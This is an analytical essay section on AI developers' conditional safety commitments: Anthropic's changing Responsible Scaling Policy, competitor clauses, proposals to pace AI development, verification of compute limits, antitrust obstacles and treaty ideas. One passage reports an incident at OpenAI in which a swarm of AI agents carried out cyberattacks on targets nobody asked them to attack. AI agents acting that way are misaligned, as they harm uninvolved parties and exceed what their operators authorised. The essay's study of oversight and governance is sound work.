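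The clause also covers models at the Critical level, the most dangerous category. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such models until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not explain whether a rival's release could end the halt.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind included a broader and vaguer condition in its February 2025 framework. It wrote that some precautions do society much less good unless all the relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. It did not name an event that would settle whether this condition had been met.

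Rivals' releases can also change how dangerous a developer judges its own model to be. In its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe, so a comparable model already on the market could make Meta's next one look less dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their thresholds for biological weapons by using a baseline from a fixed year, which rivals' later releases cannot change. OpenAI asks how much help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline.

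### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic began with a stronger promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the protections each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on competitors' behaviour, except in an emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly. Anthropic said it would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

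In October 2024 Anthropic kept the promise but added an exit condition in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote remained in the 2025 versions. OpenAI published a similar clause six months after Anthropic added the footnote.

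Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds, which concerned the ability to speed up AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

The timing has two plausible explanations, and both could be true. Anthropic may have wanted to escape a promise that was about to become burdensome, or it may have learned that nobody could apply the old thresholds reliably.

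### The three promises about competitors

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. An appendix described three situations in which competitors' behaviour would create an obligation for Anthropic.

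| Situation | What Anthropic must find | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
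| A competitor has a better precaution | Strong evidence shows that the precaution is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

All three are entry conditions. The promise that applies when Anthropic leads also has an exit condition, because the company may stop delaying once it no longer believes it is significantly ahead.

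None of these promises requires a delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest. The omission is deliberate. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it believed that pausing alone in such a race could make the world less safe.

Uncertainty also leaves Anthropic free to proceed, because its obligations begin only when there is clear evidence that the entry conditions are met. An exit condition has the opposite effect, since a party that cannot tell what its rivals are doing has no grounds to end its restraint. The company admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

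The requirement for evidence about every relevant competitor is particularly hard to meet. Suppose there are five, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others. Its chance of getting strong evidence about all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. One secretive company is enough to prevent the obligation from taking effect, even if the other four have excellent safeguards.

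If two rivals both adopted the promise that applies when competitors are careful, each could wait for the other to be careful first without breaking its word, as with the matching climate pledges described earlier. Anthropic hopes developers will solve this by openly demonstrating their safety measures, which would give their competitors the evidence they need.

### Who decides

Anthropic's own executives judge most of these questions. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on development and release. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy.

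The rules are stricter if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The report then needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

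When Anthropic's report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company and may publicly disagree with its conclusions, but cannot stop a release. The board can change the whole policy after consulting the trust, but the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

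In April Anthropic also added a sentence making clear that it might pause in situations other than the three the appendix covers. It said it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing, and the addition creates no further obligation.

### How the trigger changed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the same three promises. But Anthropic has changed its definition of a "highly capable" model, and both promises to delay depend on that definition.

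A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. In April, Anthropic compared the speed of progress with what it would expect without a significant contribution from AI. In July, it added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it had observed before AI contributed significantly.

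Suppose progress peaked at 8 units a year before AI helped much, and would now be 5 without AI's help but is 10 with it. Under the April definition, this is a doubling, because 10 is twice 5. Under the July definition, progress would have to reach 16, twice the earlier peak of 8. Anthropic also now requires that continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas before it only required that it "could".

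Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may stay steady. This explanation is reasonable, but the change also made both promises to delay harder to trigger.

Small differences in measurement soon mattered. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that the report's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, just short of a doubling. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

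On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the previous day, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

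Anthropic said it was still considering what the finding implied. The finding does not automatically require a delay, because Anthropic would also need evidence about its competitors. What its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about them in September makes either promise hard to trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was starting to help build the next generation of AI across the industry. If so, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident makes it hard to argue that every leading competitor has contained catastrophic risk.

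Outsiders can check little of this. METR wanted to publish more about Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but the company redacted them because they could help other developers move faster. Competitors would need some of that information to judge how far ahead Anthropic is.

### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic defended abandoning the original promise by pointing to the total risk from all developers. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer study the most advanced models and make them safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous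 AI development*.

The argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 2% risk of catastrophe over some period and all other developers' models together carry 8%. If Anthropic stops, the total falls unless the others' risk rises to about 10%. That could happen if its customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, or if the rest of the industry lost access to Anthropic's safety research. But rivals might slow down once they no longer had to keep up with Anthropic. Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the whole field.

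Anthropic gave up its promise before any competitor had caused the problem it feared, a situation it acknowledged "has not yet arisen". Under the 2024 footnote, it could have kept the promise until a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protections. Keeping it would have had little downside if no such rival ever appeared, but if one did, Anthropic might have had to change the policy hurriedly during a crisis.

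Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought the commitments were more binding than they were.

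The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when it would be dangerous. He asked whether the company had broken promises and whether it had benefited from people who acted on them.

Amodei has since given some evidence that Anthropic did benefit. In November he wrote that it had recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He didn't say that the pause commitment was one of these practices, but it was among the company's best-known promises. A company can gain staff and goodwill as soon as it makes such a promise, and it keeps much of that gain if it later changes the terms. Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, but that doesn't fully answer people who relied on the promise in deciding where to work.

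The change may also matter outside the company. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks of this kind have been a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If lawmakers copy leading companies' practices, a clause that excuses one company because of its rivals could eventually shape what the law requires of all of them.

### Calls to slow down together

If no company wants to pause alone, an alternative is for several to slow down at once. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

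In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The employees could not commit their companies to a joint slowdown, so the letter added to the pressure for one but did not start it.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how advanced AI might go wrong. Current models could teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

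| Step | What Anthropic would do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside experts ongoing access like that of employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents | Nothing, though Amodei wants governments to require the same of other leading companies |
| Coordination among democracies | No separate commitment | Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult |
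| Global coordination | No separate commitment | Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them |

Embedded evaluators at Anthropic could show other companies whether it keeps its promises. But to apply its own conditional clauses, Anthropic needs to know what its rivals are doing, so they would have to admit evaluators too. Amodei regards this access as the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

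Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the idea of a joint slowdown. A company gives up little by expressing support, because it can wait to slow down until the other companies and the government have agreed on terms.

Later that month several companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. In early December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported.

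### What Anthropic did without waiting

In October Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, based on the claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't. A company with that plan would expect to lose a lot by slowing down alone.

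Anthropic's next steps went somewhat further than he expected. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that work due to begin in November would start in January at the earliest, and later if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

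These measures did not depend on what competitors did. They are evidence against the view that Anthropic would only admit evaluators if acting alone, and they show that a company can sometimes withstand a delay that none of its conditional promises requires.

They are still much weaker than what Amodei wants for the industry. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones. The difference matters most if AI becomes very fast at building its successors. Even if building each new model took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a chain in which each model builds the next to about 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to four to six. Older models could keep working on the successor during the wait, so neither rule would stop progress entirely. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

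Amodei wants Congress to turn such measures into law. His outline for legislation covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules for pacing the most advanced development. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks that would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A law that applied to every leading American company would remove the fear of losing ground to domestic rivals, but not to foreign ones. To address the foreign threat, Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls.

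The critics differ over whether Anthropic should be leading this effort. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race. He thinks an industry in that position should not be allowed to police itself. The November proposals partly meet this objection because they would give much of the policing to the government.

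Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposals, including his insistence that states stay free to pass stronger laws and that companies stay liable for the harm they cause. But he disagrees with Anthropic's broader strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to stay at the front of the industry so that others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this also encourages others to build more powerful AI faster, which is not worth it if Anthropic's own practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, though he thinks it would have less influence. If the loss of influence is smaller than he thinks, Anthropic could slow down further on its own and lose little of its ability to improve the rest of the industry.

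## How far the comparison between states and AI companies holds

Researchers disagree about how much nuclear history can teach us about AI. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) describes critics who think the comparison distracts governments from writing new rules for an unprecedented technology. He replies that the debate has drawn on too little of arms control. He wants governments to try GRIT, Osgood's plan for a series of conciliatory steps. He suggests that the European Union could go first, since it is behind the United States and China in AI and less focused on military advantage.

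The EU could go first because its extra climate cuts were small, but this also meant that others might not respond. The cuts were too small to persuade larger emitters, and a party that is behind similarly has little restraint to offer.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, study failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and point out that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These are good reasons to use nuclear history as a source of ideas. But predicting whether a conditional promise will last requires knowing whether the two situations are alike in the ways that affect promises.

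### What outsiders can observe

Instruments can detect a kiloton nuclear explosion from another continent. A training run, in which a developer builds a model by feeding it data, is harder to detect because its only outward signs are heat and heavy electricity use. Most proposals for monitoring AI development therefore start with the specialised chips it needs.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre must be for monitors to miss it. They measure size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre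 above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

Monitors can also count chips, because very few companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit it is meant to evade. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach three possible limits on a single training run.

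| Limit (total operations) | With 10,000 hidden H100s | With 1,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 79 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest limit, and calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development. Two other proposals would allow runs of up to 10²⁷ operations. Satellites could help a great deal in enforcing the highest limit but hardly at all in enforcing the lowest. Governments would have to keep lowering any limit, because better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Developers could also cheat by spreading one run over several small sites.

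Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most of the technical methods for checking need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access can often do the checking instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

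AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the most optimistic case. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. It points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

But those inspectors learned how many warheads the other side had, whereas an inspector who can read a company's code may learn how to build its models. The article replies that governments can already steal most of these secrets. That is unlikely to reassure a government that still hopes to protect some of them. In 1960, Moscow offered only three inspections a year, partly because it feared spies.

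A competitor clause raises a further problem, because it may depend on whether a rival has skipped a safeguard. Outsiders can try to get past the protections on a released model, as the British government's AI institute has done with several models. They cannot easily tell how well a company guards a model against theft, or what it does with a model it uses only internally. OpenAI could therefore confirm that a rival had released a dangerous system without safeguards much more easily than that it had created one.

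Poor verification makes AI safety commitments harder to establish, but it does not mean they will fail. The 1958 halt to nuclear testing was also hard to verify, yet the Soviet Union ended it by openly resuming tests.

### How many rivals have to hold back

Three governments took part in the 1958 halt, and French tests still gave Khrushchev an argument for leaving. The later halt survived Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests, which mattered little to the balance between the major powers.

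AI companies that commit to restraint may find it harder than states did to ignore those that don't. Once a company publishes a trained model, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it, whereas a North Korean test did not give other countries a bomb. The number of capable developers is also likely to grow. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky expected a small group of companies to build the next generation of the most capable models, but warned that falling costs would bring in more. However, the chip industry is concentrated, so a few governments could restrict supplies to a developer that refused to cooperate.

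Rival AI developers may also have more reason than nuclear states did to be careful for their own sake. A country that tested a bomb mainly threatened others, but a company that loses control of an AI system could harm its own country as much as any other. If every developer believed this danger was serious enough, each would prefer caution whatever the others did, and they would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. But Hatz's review found that AI lacks the international agreement about danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. AI also has many more peaceful uses than nuclear tests, so a broad pause would mean giving up more benefits.

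### Investors, customers and governments

Unlike a government that stopped nuclear testing, an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers, and then the investment it needs to build the next one. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a company abandoning restraint under such pressure. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical situation. Google had not made the promise conditional on what competitors did, so a company may treat its rivals' behaviour as grounds for dropping a commitment even without having stated that condition.

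Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, AI companies have governments above them, which is the strongest reason to expect that they could do better than the nuclear powers. Congress could impose the same rule on every American developer and punish those that broke it, so none would have to trust the others. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' call in July for government help with pacing AI. But the American and Chinese governments would still be in much the same position as the nuclear powers, with no government above them.

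Courts can also give a voluntary promise some force. Wildeford explains that when a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do. A developer that abandons a common safety practice could therefore be liable for the harm that follows. But if most developers' policies let them relax that practice when a rival does, the developer could argue that it followed the industry's standard.

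### Competition law

Eisenhower and Macmillan made matching offers to suspend tests on the same day in August 1958. If two American AI companies arranged something similar, they might break the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A joint pause is a hard case because the companies would be agreeing to produce less, which the Act was designed to prevent. A well-drafted pause might survive in court, but the risk of a lawsuit could still deter companies.

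Existing antitrust protections don't help much. Federal law shields some joint research from the strictest treatment, but not agreements that restrict output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Two months later, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted to make sure AI companies did not break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that competition law might prevent it.

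Competition law restricts a company less when it acts alone than when it acts by agreement with others. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing might be lawful by itself, because a company can make it without anyone's agreement. The promise to assist is legally riskier, since the other project would presumably have to consent. Competition law therefore gives companies a reason to prefer separate conditional promises to a joint one, even though separate promises let each company wait for the others.

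Congress could solve this by permitting temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. Felstead also suggests that companies ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out, which needs no new law.

### What a developer can do during a pause

American and Soviet weapons laboratories kept designing bombs during the moratorium, and by 1961 Khrushchev was complaining about the backlog of untested designs. The work an AI developer could do during a pause depends on what it has agreed to hold back.

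| What the developer holds back | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Use the model internally, including for research, and train larger ones |
| Large training runs | Try new methods on a small scale, improve existing models, collect data and build data centres |
| Research on more capable models | Sell existing models and work on making them safer |

If a company only delays a release, it loses revenue but can keep advancing. A halt to large training runs restrains it more, but much useful research needs few chips. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of computers that size.

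Some ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so during a halt to large training runs, AI researchers would build up a backlog of designs that might not work, as the bomb designers did. They could still learn much more from small experiments than bomb designers could learn without a test. This makes the halt easier to keep, but it also makes breaking it more tempting, because a developer could have months of new ideas to try and a larger stock of chips to try them on.

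Scher, whose institute favours an international halt, would restrict the research too. He lists 28 ways to support such a ban or check compliance with it, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and sting operations. He guesses that making the research a crime would reduce it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI systems come to do most of the research, anyone breaking the ban could copy and hide those systems more easily than they could hide human scientists.

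### How fast a lead could disappear

In 1961 experts thought the American nuclear lead might last only two or three years without atmospheric tests. Leads in AI are probably shorter. Anthropic has written that democracies are well ahead of China in computing power but that Chinese companies are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops completely, the rival catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, its lead lasts a year. If it stops while AI tools double the rival's speed, the rival catches up in three months. An AI developer might not be able to wait as long as Kennedy, who took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests.

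The delay would also come at a different stage. Kennedy learned of the Soviet tests at once but took time to respond. An AI developer with chips already in place could restart a training run quickly but might need months to discover that a rival had cheated. Faster detection would therefore protect an AI agreement more than greater readiness to respond.

Theft could reduce the advantage a developer gains by cheating. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even very strict security would not keep key AI ideas secret for long. A developer that raced ahead in secret might then lose much of its advantage to spies. A careful leader might also lose much of its lead this way, and with it the time it was counting on for safety work.

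### Two proposals for binding rules

Karnofsky's paper sets out a gradual route from company promises to law. The promises, which he calls if-then commitments, require certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that governments sign a conditional AI safety treaty. In both proposals, the main trigger is the danger of the model rather than a rival's behaviour.

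| | If-then commitments | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests suggest that a model has a specified dangerous capability, or is close to it | A model trained with more than a set amount of computing power poses an unacceptable risk |
| Judge | The company at first, later with outside auditors and regulators | A network of government AI safety institutes |
| Enforcement | Scrutiny by the board and the public at first, then regulation | Each member state makes sure that developers pause |

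Karnofsky's example of a trigger is a model that could guide a person without special expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. With the model's help, someone with, say, a college education, $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of success. The developer would have to stop users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model. If it could not, it should not release the model or even keep it.

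Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to turn tested commitments into law after about two years. That period ended in September 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on companies' frameworks, but in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and no law stopped it. Wildeford had warned that turning voluntary commitments into law might be too slow a process for AI. Aviation companies had decades to turn voluntary practices into rules, and regulators could learn from accidents that killed a limited number of people.

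Karnofsky himself raised the main objection, that careful developers might keep their commitments while careless ones rushed ahead. He suggested an "escape clause" that would release a company from its commitments if a developer outside the system was close to building a more capable model. This protects the company from falling behind, but it removes the safeguards when the public may need them most. If a law covered all American developers, they would need the clause only against foreign rivals.

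Under the treaty, government institutes would examine the inner workings of any model above the computing threshold, and its developer would have to convince them that the risk was acceptable. The company would no longer make the decision, but its own country might still do so. Scholefield and colleagues note that security rules may prevent institutes from fully testing models built abroad. Each institute might therefore judge its own country's companies, and other governments would have to accept its findings. The tests are also immature, and the British institute has said that they cannot certify a model as safe.

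A more basic objection is that the leading countries may refuse to join. When the Existential Risk Observatory published a summary of the treaty, one reader replied that dominant countries rarely give up an advantage, and cited the difficulty of getting large polluters to accept meaningful carbon limits. Scholefield and colleagues agree that the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. They suggest attracting members by sharing the benefits of AI and restricting trade with countries that stay out. Trade restrictions might persuade a small country, but imposing them on the United States or China would be costly and might not work.

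A member that detected a violation would still need a way to make the violator stop. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to each state, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after detection. The CTBT has a similar weakness, since nobody can compel the remaining countries to ratify it.

IFP, an American policy institute, recommends a smaller first step, in which the United States would use its existing talks with China to draft guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of checking compliance. Neither government would have to pause anything to begin this work, and with the preparation done, they could start a pause sooner if they later agreed to one.
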